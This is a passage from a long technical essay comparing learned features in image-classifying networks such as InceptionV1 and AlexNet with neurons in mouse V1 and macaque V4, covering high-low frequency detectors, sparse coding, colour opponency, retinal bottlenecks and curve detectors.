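The most serious mismatch might be that high-low frequency detectors are a recognizable family among many in the same network layer, while in the mouse the frequency difference looks more like a general tendency of V1 receptive fields. The only artificial cells that went through Ding and colleagues' procedure were simulated simple and complex cells. Ordinary units from the middle of a classifier might also show some frequency difference between two parts of their receptive fields if tested the same way.

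The stages of InceptionV1 are hard to match to those of the mouse visual system. A third of the way through InceptionV1, an image has already passed through layers with units like simple and complex cells. Mouse V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and Ding and colleagues found cells like simple, complex and bipartite ones together in its upper layers. The detector appears early in both systems only in a broad sense. The connected mouse neurons prefer somewhat more tolerant targets, but too weakly to establish an order of stages within V1.

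Schubert and colleagues traced the signal from the network's high-low frequency detectors to units that respond to object boundaries. Ding and colleagues showed which boundaries excite the digital twins of bipartite mouse neurons, but they have not identified the cells that receive the neurons' signal, so it is unknown whether later mouse neurons ignore polarity, as the network's boundary detectors do. Behavioural experiments show only that mice can use texture to separate a figure from its background. Ding and colleagues note that earlier experiments concentrated on differences in orientation or phase, and suggest spatial frequency as an additional cue. Training mice to find a figure that differs from its background only in spatial frequency would test that suggestion.

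### Second-order detectors before the networks

Vision scientists had a model for cells that detect boundaries without a change in brightness long before anyone described the network units. It has three steps: filter, rectify and filter again. In its simplest form, the response is

$$r=\max\left(0,\;\sum_x w(x)\,\big|(g*I)(x)\big|\right)$$

The small filter $g$ measures fine pattern at every position $x$ of the image $I$. Taking the absolute value removes the difference between light and dark stripes. The larger filter $w$ is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it then compares the amount of fine pattern on the two sides.

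Suppose that $g$ gives 1, −1, 1, −1 at four positions on the left, where the image has fine stripes, and 0 at four positions on the right, where it is plain. Rectification turns the values on the left into 1, 1, 1, 1, which add up to 4, so $r$ is 4 − 0 = 4. Without rectification, they would add up to 0, the same as on the right, and the boundary would disappear. If the stripes cover both sides, $r$ is 4 − 4 = 0. Rectification therefore lets the second filter respond to texture the way a simple cell responds to brightness.

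A high-low frequency detector fits this scheme with one addition. Let $E_H$ and $E_L$ be the rectified outputs of a fine and a coarse filter:

$$r=\max\left(0,\;\sum_x w(x)\,\big[E_H(x)-E_L(x)\big]\right)$$

Setting $w$ to +1 on the left and −1 on the right gives the toy detector. Schubert and colleagues also mention that each column of the real weights has a 1-2-1 pattern, much like the Sobel filter, a standard image-processing tool for finding brightness edges. The units seem to apply an edge filter to maps of fine and coarse texture.

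Researchers already knew of neurons that behave somewhat like high-low frequency detectors. In the 1990s, Zhou and Baker reported neurons in area 18 of the cat's visual cortex that responded to boundaries in contrast as well as in brightness. Zhan and Baker added to this work in 2006, and other researchers found similar neurons in monkeys. These neurons usually respond less to boundaries in contrast than to boundaries in brightness, but they prefer about the same orientation in both.

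In earlier experiments, mice learned to tell two orientations apart on ordinary gratings, and then saw gratings in which only the contrast of a noise pattern rose and fell. They could still do the task, but much less well. Neurons in V1 and a neighbouring visual area responded more weakly and less selectively to the contrast gratings, but their preferred orientations were broadly the same. The experiments show that mice have some second-order visual ability, but they don't show that mice have high-low frequency detectors, because the gratings varied in contrast and not in spatial frequency.

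Andreas Tolias, a co-author of the mouse paper, says in a University of Göttingen press release that classic simple and complex cells respond to edges in brightness, whereas the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency. But some neurons in cats and monkeys respond to both kinds of edge, so they do not fit neatly into either group. It is also unclear how the two-part neurons would respond to a plain brightness edge, because none of the four types of grating image was designed to test this.

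The network finding added something more specific than second-order detection. An ordinary filter-rectify-filter detector with one fine filter responds as well to fine texture beside a blank area as to fine texture beside coarse. A detector that sets fine and coarse filters against each other responds best to a change of frequency. Schubert and colleagues found that training on labelled photographs produces this arrangement in several networks, and they could trace the signal from its inputs to the units that use it. No one has traced the signal this way for the cat or mouse neurons.

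The network finding doesn't seem to have been necessary for the mouse finding. The inception loop starts from recordings and doesn't require the experimenter to specify a frequency boundary in advance. The work on network units provided a name and a possible function for the neurons found this way. The case for learning about brains from networks would be stronger if researchers had used the network units to predict a property of the mouse neurons that nobody had measured yet.

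### An experiment on both systems

The missing experiment would show the same images to the network units and the mouse neurons and measure tolerance in both by the same method. Much of it could be done without animals, because InceptionV1 can run on any image and Ding and colleagues have released their data and image-synthesis code.

The first set of images would contain a fine pattern beside a coarse one. The experimenter would rotate the boundary, change the ratio of the two frequencies, shift each pattern separately, and blank out or lower the contrast of one side at a time. Shifting the patterns would show whether the response depends on the exact position of the coarse one. Blanking a side would show whether its pattern suppresses the response or just fails to excite it. Lowering the contrast would show whether the detectors respond to frequency or only to higher contrast on one side.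 A second set of images, with plain brightness edges, would show how far the detectors prefer second-order edges, which are defined by a change in pattern rather than brightness.

The pictures that Ding and colleagues fed to the twin were 64 by 36 pixels, and each pixel covered about two degrees of the mouse's view. Their fine gratings therefore had cycles of roughly 3 to 8 pixels, while the coarsest had cycles of about 30, nearly the height of the picture. Cycles of the same pixel size would fill a different share of a network unit's receptive field if that field were a different size. It makes more sense to scale the patterns to each receptive field and compare responses across the same range of frequency ratios. The images should also be grey, because the mice saw no colour and bright greens and magentas slightly excite the network's fine-pattern inputs.

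The next step would be to compute twenty VEIs for each network unit with the settings used for the mouse. The experimenter would have to measure each unit at one fixed position in the image. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so taking a unit's highest output across the whole image would make every unit look tolerant to shifts. The experimenter could then apply the two-part recipe, the bipartite index and the frequency comparison in the same way as for the neurons.

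This test should cover all 256 units of mixed3a and units from a copy of the network with random weights, not only the fifteen detectors. If the fifteen differed from the rest in having a tolerant fine side and a fixed coarse side, the match with the mouse would be much stronger. If both sides were equally tolerant, the systems would share a preference for frequency contrast but not the invariance that gives bipartite neurons their name. If most units were bipartite with a finer variable part, the mouse result might reflect the procedure, or learning from photographs in general, more than a particular kind of detector.

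A network unit's responses can be measured exactly, but a neuron's preferences are estimated from noisy recordings using a fitted model, its "twin". A further control would test whether this procedure changes the apparent preferences of a high-low frequency detector. Ding and colleagues put their simulated simple and complex cells through the same noise and model fitting, and the same could be done with a detector from the network. If the original unit tolerates variation on its coarse side but its twin does not, the fixed part found in the mouse neurons might also be a product of the procedure.

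In the last step, the experimenter would show the neurons' VEIs to the network units, and show the mice synthetic boundaries and images made for the network units. Showing the VEIs to the network units would test the preprint's statement about activation, provided that the layer's other units were measured for comparison, since a strong image may excite many units at once. The most useful stimuli for the mice would be those to which the two toy models respond differently, above all a coarse pattern shifted by half a cycle while the fine pattern stays in place.

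## Oriented edges and colour contrast

Researchers found oriented edge detectors in the brain long before they found them in trained networks, whereas they found high-low frequency detectors in networks first. Networks trained for quite different purposes have since developed filters like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Oriented edge detectors are therefore the most reliable match between networks and brains, but the match is hard to interpret because so many different causes produce it.

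### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether simple cells could result from an efficient way of describing natural scenes. They treated a small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a sum of patterns called basis functions, $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$. Many sets of patterns can describe any patch. Olshausen and Field looked for a set in which a few large coefficients are enough for each patch, which makes the code sparse. They did this by minimizing

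$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, with weight λ and scale σ. One choice for $S$ is $\log(1+x^2)$. With σ = 1, $S$ sums to 0.69 for coefficients of 1 and 0, and to 0.81 for two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares. The penalty is therefore lower when the activity is in one coefficient than when two share it.

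Training starts from random patterns. For each patch, the computer finds the coefficients that minimize $E$, and after every hundred patches it adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest and 192 patterns, each 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were oriented, confined to a small part of the patch and selective for a band of spatial frequencies, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

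Edges explain this result. Describing a short edge with gratings that cross the whole patch takes many coefficients, because many gratings have to line up at the edge and cancel out everywhere else. One edge-shaped pattern in the right place reproduces most of the edge. If photographs contain many short edges, edge-shaped patterns lower the penalty.

The oriented, localized patterns depend on the photographs as well as on the demand for sparseness. When Olshausen and Field trained the method on artificial images made of a few bright or dark pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used images made of a few gratings, it learned gratings that filled the patch.

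Principal component analysis, an older method, finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. On the same photographs, most of these patterns spread over the whole patch and look nothing like cortical receptive fields. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from images with the same mix of spatial frequencies but random phases. Randomizing the phases destroys edges, because an edge exists only where the phases of many frequencies line up. Principal component analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which randomizing the phases does not change.

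### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, arrived at similar filters by looking for outputs that are statistically independent. Let $x$ be the pixels of a patch, $W$ a table with one filter in each row, and $u=Wx$ the filters' outputs. After subtracting the average patch, the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance if

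$$W^{\mathsf T}W=\langle xx^{\mathsf T}\rangle^{-1}$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. This condition leaves the filters largely undetermined. If $W$ satisfies it, so does $RW$ for any rotation $R$, because the rotation cancels out in the product. One solution consists of the principal components, and another consists of tiny centre-surround filters, which compare a spot with the ring around it. Bell and Sejnowski note that these roughly resemble cells in the retina.

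Independence is a stronger condition. It requires the probability of any combination of outputs to equal the product of their separate probabilities:

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_i p_i(u_i)$$

Independent component analysis searches for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski applied it to 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects, and most of the 144 resulting filters were localized and oriented. The search for independence also produced sparse outputs, which are usually near zero but occasionally very large. Kurtosis, which is high for such outputs and zero for a bell curve, averaged 10.0 for the independent components, compared with 4.5 for the centre-surround filters and 3.7 for the principal components.

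The two methods overlap more than their stated goals suggest. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their algorithm in effect assumes sparse components, so it is less surprising that it found some. The results also depend on how the photographs were prepared. Most of their filters responded to very fine detail, but when they used Olshausen's images and filtering method, they got Gabor-like patterns at several scales.

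### Learned filters beside recorded cells

Gabor-like filters can still differ from real simple cells in their proportions. The patterns that Olshausen and Field obtained had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in the preferred range is about 2.1 times the lowest for the learned patterns and 2.8 times for the cells. The learned patterns were also stubbier, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for the cells. Olshausen and Field call these values reasonably similar. That is fair for a model that was not fitted to neural data, but the differences are not small.

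Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, made a fuller comparison with macaque V1, using whole distributions and not just averages. The filters matched the cells well in spatial frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, and the length and aspect ratio of the receptive fields, but not in preferred spatial frequency. The filters' preferred frequencies depend partly on the size of the pixels and patches, so such a model is probably least reliable on this property. Later work with films instead of still images improved the match.

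In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Ringach (2002) found that Gabor functions described the recorded cells well, but that sparse coding and independent component analysis produced filters with more alternating light and dark bands than the cells had. Neither method produced the broad, blob-like fields with weak orientation preferences that are common in monkey V1.

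Olshausen and Field found oriented filters with all three forms of the sparseness penalty they tried, so orientation gives little reason to prefer one form of sparseness over another. In 2007, Rehn and Sommer reproduced the variety of receptive field shapes recorded in the visual cortex with a sparse code that limits how many units are active, instead of penalizing the size of their activity. This suggests that the detailed shapes are better evidence about the brain's code than orientation alone.

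A match in shape also gives little evidence about how the cortex would learn such a code. Olshausen and Field's method adjusts each pattern using the error left after all the active patterns have contributed to the reconstruction, so a synapse would need a signal that carries this error. Bell and Sejnowski likewise concede that their learning rule uses information from across the output layer, and that critics could call it biologically implausible.

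### First-layer filters and colour

Image classifiers learn similar filters without being trained for sparseness or independence. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet to label photographs and published pictures of the 96 filters in its first layer. Many are oriented gratings at various frequencies, and others are coloured blobs. First-layer filters are easy to inspect as small colour pictures because their weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels.

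AlexNet's first layer was split into two halves that ran on separate processors. In every training run, one half developed mostly colourless filters and the other mostly coloured ones. Olah and colleagues counted the two kinds in InceptionV1 and found that Gabor filters make up 44% of the first layer and colour-contrast units 42%. A colour-contrast unit responds to one colour on one side of its receptive field and the opposite colour on the other.

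In the primate visual system, opponent cells also compare colours. A single-opponent cell, of which the retina has many, is excited by light in one part of the spectrum and inhibited by light in another, so a large patch of uniform colour can drive it. A double-opponent cell in the cortex also compares places. A simple version for red and green computes

$$r=\max\big(0,\;(R_{\text{left}}-G_{\text{left}})-(R_{\text{right}}-G_{\text{right}})\big)$$

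A colour contrast detector responds strongly to red beside green and not at all to red on both sides. It is the toy high-low frequency detector with red and green in place of fine and coarse pattern. It is simpler to build because the pixels or cones already supply the red and green signals, whereas a network has to compute the amounts of fine and coarse pattern first.

InceptionV1's colour-contrast units, which have two opposed sides, resemble double-opponent cells more than single-opponent ones. De and Horwitz (2021), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, found that a Gabor function described most double-opponent cells better than the traditional model of a round centre and surrounding ring. A circular centre with a crescent-shaped surround did nearly as well. Both shapes are lopsided enough to respond to a colour boundary in a particular direction,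 as the network units do, while a centre and ring would fit those units poorly.

*Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) compares networks with the brain using physiologists' categories. It reports both single- and double-opponent units in the early layers of trained networks, in proportions that depend on the width of a narrow layer near the input.

Colour opponency may need even less explanation than orientation. The red and green values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. Removing the correlation this way gives a brightness signal and an opponent signal. Pairwise correlations are enough to produce colour opponency, but not localized, oriented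 edge filters.

The colour axes may also differ between the two systems. A network receives the red, green and blue values of a camera image, whereas a macaque has three types of cone whose sensitivities overlap, two of them heavily. The contrast between red and green in a network's weights is therefore not the same comparison that a ganglion cell makes between cones. A quantitative test would first have to convert the training images to cone responses.

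### A bottleneck between retina and cortex

Sparse coding and classifiers don't explain why cells in the retina mostly have centre-surround receptive fields, while sharply oriented ones are typical only of V1. If oriented filters suit natural images so well, we would expect the retina to have more of them.

In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) suspected that the optic nerve shapes early visual representations because it has far fewer fibres than the cortex has cells. They trained convolutional networks to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. The first two layers represented the retina and the later ones the cortex. They varied the number of channels in the second layer, which was the retina's output, while keeping 32 channels in each cortical layer.

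When the second layer had 32 channels, and therefore no bottleneck, it developed mostly oriented filters. With four, two or one channels, it developed centre-surround filters, and oriented filters appeared one layer later, in the first layer of the model cortex. Lindsey and colleagues measured orientation preference as the ratio of a unit's response to a bar at its best orientation to its response to a bar at right angles to that. A unit with no orientation preference would have a ratio of 1.

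| Filters | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Retina's output, one channel | 1.56 |
| First cortical layer | 3.05 |
| Second cortical layer | 2.57 |
| Random noise | 1.97 |

The noise value is a needed baseline because even a random filter responds slightly better to some orientations than others. The retinal filters were rounder than random filters, so the bottleneck did not just prevent them from developing structure.

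Cutting the number of channels reduces both the number of neurons and the number of cell types. To separate the two, Lindsey and colleagues let each retinal neuron have its own weights, so that the network could have few neurons but many types. Centre-surround filters still appeared, and the neurons fell into two clusters, one with light centres and one with dark, much like the ON and OFF cells of a real retina. This network had too many weights to train from scratch, so its later layers started with weights from an ordinary trained network, which makes the test somewhat less independent.

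A second narrow layer, added to represent the relay between the retina and the cortex, also developed centre-surround filters. Oriented filters again appeared where the number of channels increased. When Lindsey and colleagues left out the bottleneck and instead added noise to the images and a penalty on activity, the retinal filters stayed oriented. Earlier theorists had obtained centre-surround filters by combining noise with a penalty on firing, but that explanation apparently does not apply to this kind of network.

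Lindsey and colleagues changed one constraint and the order of the features changed with it, so their experiment is better evidence of why a feature forms than another picture of learned filters would be. It shows that a bottleneck can be enough to produce the order found in animals, at least in small networks. Animals differ from these networks in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the optic nerve produces the order in them.

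The depth of the model's cortex also affected its retina. With a deep cortex, a linear filter could predict the retina's output quite well, and most of the image could be reconstructed from that output. With a shallow cortex, the retina's output was less linear and kept less of the image, but separated the object categories better. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with the difference between primates, whose most common retinal cells respond roughly linearly, and mice, whose most common type seems to detect predators overhead.

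*Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) reports a similar effect of depth in colour networks with two to five layers. First-layer filters in the shallowest networks responded strongly to fewer images and favoured particular categories more. Slapik did not vary a bottleneck, so the result supports the claim about depth but not the explanation of centre-surround filters. If either result applies to animals, early features may differ between a mouse and a monkey even when both see the same scenes.

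### Random receptive fields

All these models attribute the filters to learning or optimization. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, instead treated receptive fields as random patterns that are smooth and confined to a small area. They specified the covariance between the weights at two positions, $t$ and $t'$:

$$C(t,t')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|t-t'\|^2}{2f^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|t-c\|^2+\|t'-c\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

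Here $c$ is the centre of the receptive field, $s$ sets its size, and $f$ sets how smoothly the weights vary. A small window on a smooth random pattern often contains a light region next to a dark one. Many random receptive fields therefore look roughly like those of simple cells and have some orientation preference, although they were not trained to detect edges.

Pandey and colleagues compared the model with the receptive fields of 8,358 mouse V1 neurons, mapped with random black and white images. After moving all the fields to a common centre, they fitted the model's two parameters, $s$ and $f$. The normalized difference between the model's covariances and the recorded ones was 0.30, compared with 0.98 for weights drawn as pure noise and 0.97 for smooth patterns not confined to one place. The model thus captured much of the population's structure. On most of the artificial tasks they tried,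 networks with fixed random weights drawn from the model needed fewer units and training examples than networks with unstructured random weights.

A match in covariance does not show that the individual receptive fields are random, though. Consider a population of perfect Gabor patches with envelopes of width $s$ and random phases, and draw their frequencies and orientations from a round bell curve. If $k$ is the frequency vector of a patch, in radians per pixel, with a standard deviation of $1/f$ in each direction, averaging over phase and frequency gives

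$$\langle G(t)\,G(t')\rangle\;\propto\; e^{-\frac{\|t-c\|^2+\|t'-c\|^2}{2s^2}}\,\big\langle\cos\big(k\cdot(t-t')\big)\big\rangle = C(t,t')$$

This is exactly the covariance of the random model. This measure can therefore fail to distinguish a population of regular edge detectors from a population of irregular blobs, just as principal component analysis fails to distinguish photographs with edges from those without. To tell the two populations apart, researchers would have to compare the shapes of single receptive fields, as Ringach did in the macaque. That would be harder in these mouse data because some of the irregularity in each map is probably measurement noise.

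The random model is still a useful baseline. A smooth, localized receptive field with a preferred orientation is weak evidence of learning, and so is a population with the right average size and smoothness. A property that depends on the structure of natural scenes would be better evidence. One candidate is how sparsely the filters respond to photographs. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7 to 20. The relevant evidence is the increase, because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the patterns are, so even the random starting patterns gave a positive value.

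The two numbers in the random model also come from the recorded cells, so the model cannot explain why receptive fields have that size and smoothness. Learned models can at least offer an explanation, and experimenters can test it by changing the images, the task or the architecture. Olshausen and Field did this with artificial images, and Lindsey and colleagues did it with a bottleneck. In both cases, the filters changed in a way that smooth random weights alone would not lead us to expect.

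## Curves and contour shape

Smooth random weights often give a filter some preference for orientation, so oriented edges are a fairly easy feature for networks and brains to share. Curvature is a more demanding test of similarity because untrained networks show much less selectivity for it than trained ones. Researchers have shown the same images to network units and to neurons in area V4 of the macaque, and fitted the responses of both with the same equation. Ding and colleagues did not make this comparison for high-low frequency detectors.

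### Curvature tuning in monkey V4

In 1999, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported that many V4 neurons respond selectively to single angles and curves, each neuron preferring a particular sharpness and direction. An object's outline contains many such features at once, so they next tested V4 neurons with whole shapes. In *Shape Representation in Area V4* (2001), they combined convex and concave pieces of boundary into closed shapes and showed them at various rotations. The set had 366 images by their count and 362 by the count in later work.

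A V4 cell typically responded to several very different shapes. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, which reuses the recordings, the shapes that drew a response from a given cell usually had a similar piece of boundary in the same place, although no cell's responses fitted a single overall shape. For example, a cell might respond to any shape with a sharp point on its left side, whatever the rest of the outline looked like.

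The angular position and curvature model, or APC model, puts this into an equation. It describes shape $i$ as a list of boundary pieces. Piece $j$ has a curvature $c_{ij}$, which runs from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angle $a_{ij}$ around the shape's centre. The predicted response is

$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

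Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the preferred curvature and angle, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how quickly the response falls off away from them, and $k$ sets the scale. The response depends only on the piece of boundary that fits best.

One well-fitted cell had a preferred curvature of 1.0, with a width of 0.39, and a preferred angle of 180 degrees (the left side of the shape), with a width of 23 degrees. A sharp point on the left gives the full response, $k$. If the point moves 45 degrees around the outline, the predicted response drops to $0.15k$. If it stays on the left but blunts to a curvature of 0.5, the predicted response is $0.44k$, provided nothing else in the outline fits better.

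The median correlation between the model and the recorded responses was 0.48 across the study's 109 cells, so the model leaves most of the variation in a typical cell's responses unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, since the monkeys usually saw each shape only three to five times. The model also starts from a hand-made list of curvatures and angles, so it can describe what a neuron prefers but not how the brain gets from an image to that preference.

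### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

A network unit computes its response from pixels, so a unit that behaved like a V4 neuron could help explain the neuron's tuning as well as describe it. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for such units in AlexNet, using the approach that Entezari and Bair later applied to blur. They showed the network the V4 shapes in white on black, up to 32 pixels across, and measured 22,096 units, counting each channel again after steps such as rectification. Although AlexNet had been trained on photographs, the plain shapes evoked about as wide a range of responses in its convolutional layers as photographs did.

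Many units responded to few or none of the shapes, so Pospisil and colleagues removed units whose response sparsity fell outside the range they had found in V4. For each remaining unit, they tried 16 values of each of the model's four tuning parameters (65,536 combinations) and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

From AlexNet's second convolutional layer onward, the median correlation in each layer was somewhat higher than in V4. This comparison favors the network because its responses have no noise. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The best V4 cell had a correlation of 0.80, and several AlexNet units came close to this but none matched it.

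Two controls show that these fits are meaningful. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the top of the trained network's range, so the architecture alone does not produce the tuning. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the flexibility of the fitted model does not explain the fits either.

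The results do not show how common the tuning is in each system. Pasupathy and Connor chose cells that seemed sensitive to complex shape in preliminary tests, whereas a unit in AlexNet only had to respond to enough of the shapes to be included.

### Keeping a preference when the shape moves

V4 neurons tend to keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. To measure this, let $p_i$ be the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position $i$. Pospisil and colleagues defined translation invariance as

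$$\mathrm{TI}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

Suppose three shapes evoke responses of 10, 6 and 2 at the centre and 5, 3 and 1 off to one side. The responses off to one side are half as large but follow the same pattern, so TI is 1.

Unit 113 of AlexNet's second convolutional layer shows why shape preferences need to be tested at more than one position. When the shapes were centred, its responses correlated at 0.78 with the angular position and curvature (APC) model, and it appeared to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre. Only AlexNet's four deepest layers had a median translation invariance (TI) near or above that of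 39 V4 neurons from another study.

Convolution does not guarantee this kind of tolerance, because how a single copy of a unit responds to a displaced shape depends on its weights. In the untrained network, TI fell more than the fit to the APC model did, and units in the deepest layers very rarely reached the trained network's median.

The unit that came closest to V4 on both measures, in the second-to-last layer, had a correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. It responded most strongly to photographs of starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears. Other highly ranked units in the deep layers responded to balls or to wolves. Photographs drove such units several times as strongly as the best plain shape did, and more than eight times as strongly in the last layer, so the outline is probably only part of what they respond to. In the second convolutional layer, the highly ranked units responded as well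 to lines in a bedspread as to the edges of objects. Pospisil and colleagues think the best models of V4 curvature neurons are in the third to fifth convolutional layers, where the units more often responded to parts of an object's outline, such as the underside of a dog's paw.

These photographs show that a shared stimulus set can miss a lot, but comparing responses to one is still a much stricter test than judging two synthesized pictures to be alike. The shapes were fixed before anyone looked at AlexNet, and the correlations and TI values could have been low, as they were with random weights. A pair of pictures also shows only what two detectors prefer, while responses to 362 shapes also show what each detector does not respond to. The main limit is that the APC model can find only the tuning it describes.

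Pospisil and colleagues also matched each V4 neuron directly with the AlexNet unit that best predicted its responses. On held-out shapes, the APC model predicted better for 56 neurons and the AlexNet unit for 53, but the difference was significant for only 21. The model and the unit mostly captured the same part of a neuron's behaviour. This is a good result for a network that was not trained on neural data, although choosing the best of 22,096 units gave it many chances to find a match.

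### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Images synthesized to activate these units always contained a curve, even when the optimization also rewarded variety. These images did not show how the units behave at ordinary levels of activity, so the team mostly studied one unit, mixed3b 379, across its full range of activity.

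Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. Strong activations nearly always came from curves. But the unit fires for only 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the patches that excite it weakly. To weigh rare strong responses against common weak ones, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

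They argue that much of the rest comes from labelling errors, because tracing the activation back through the previous layer often revealed a faint curve in the patch. This is plausible, but the trace runs through curve detectors in that layer, so it could make an ambiguous patch look more curved than it is.

In a cleaner test using drawn curves, each unit responded most at one orientation and less as the curve turned away from it. Together, the ten units' preferred orientations covered most of the circle. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius. Colour and brightness made little difference. The best drawings raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. However, some barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

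These units may differ from the V4 neurons in whether they distinguish convex from concave curves. A U-shaped arc can be the bottom of a disc, where it is convex and below the centre, or a dent in the top of a larger shape, where it is concave and above the centre. The APC model treats these as opposites, but a curve detector that ignores brightness might respond equally to both. Running the V4 shape set through the ten units and fitting the APC model to their responses would settle this with very little computing.

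### The circuit from edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The layer conv2d2 has units for small concentric curves and for lines with short perpendicular strokes. More complete curve detectors appear in mixed3a, but these also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call this weak response an echo, and it is gone in mixed3b.

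The weights suggest how the network removes them. Olah and colleagues show in their article on equivariance that each later curve detector gets positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. They picked four detectors with especially clean weights, so the weights between other detectors are probably messier.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each early curve detector has a response of 1 to its preferred curve and 0.3 to the opposite curve. A later unit adds the response of the matching early detector and subtracts half the response of the opposite one. Its response to the preferred curve is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85. For the opposite curve, the result is 0.3 − (0.5 × 1) = −0.2, which rectification sets to zero.

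In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the algorithm by writing the weights of a small network by hand, without training. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The account is therefore complete enough to reproduce the tuning, which is a higher standard than plausibly explaining the weights. It is less clear whether the handwritten units would also match the learned ones on photographs, where texture and clutter affect the response.

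Brain researchers don't have a list of connection weights for V4, but they can look for a circuit in a model of a V4 neuron. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* describes a network with 60 million parameters that predicts responses in V4, and compressed versions that predict comparably well with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer. The compressed models are small enough to analyze part by part. Any circuit found in one is still a hypothesis about the real neuron, because a different circuit could produce the same responses.

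### Single units or combinations of units

InceptionV1 also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps between the ten curve detectors. A neuroscientist who compared only single units with V4 neurons would have to decide whether a double curve unit counts as a curve detector.

Sparse autoencoders that Gorton trained on the network split one double curve unit, mixed3b 359, mainly into three features: one for each of the two curve orientations and one that was still a double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on feature activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features grew.

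This supports the idea that the unit carries two separate signals. It also shows that the list of features depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. The layer's double curve feature almost disappears when the penalty is made heavier, so the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends on the method used to find them.

The choice of which units to decompose together also matters. InceptionV1 splits each of these layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton at first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a single branch, but autoencoders trained on the whole of mixed3b found features that spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with five-by-five filters. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which may be why researchers could find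 them as single units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* adds examples of features that extend across layers.

If a V4 neuron corresponds to a combination of units in the artificial network, a search through single units will miss the match. A search through an autoencoder's features could find it, but with eight candidate features for every unit, there are also many more chances for an accidental match. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how many matches to expect from the larger number of candidates alone.

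Neurons may also carry mixed signals. A sparse autoencoder could in principle separate them, but it would need a lot of data. Gorton's training used 5 billion sets of activations, while the V4 experiments described next used at most 12,075 images per session and yielded about a dozen neurons each time. A digital twin could supply as many predicted responses as needed, but the autoencoder might then find the twin's features instead of the neurons'.

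### Digital twins of V4 neurons

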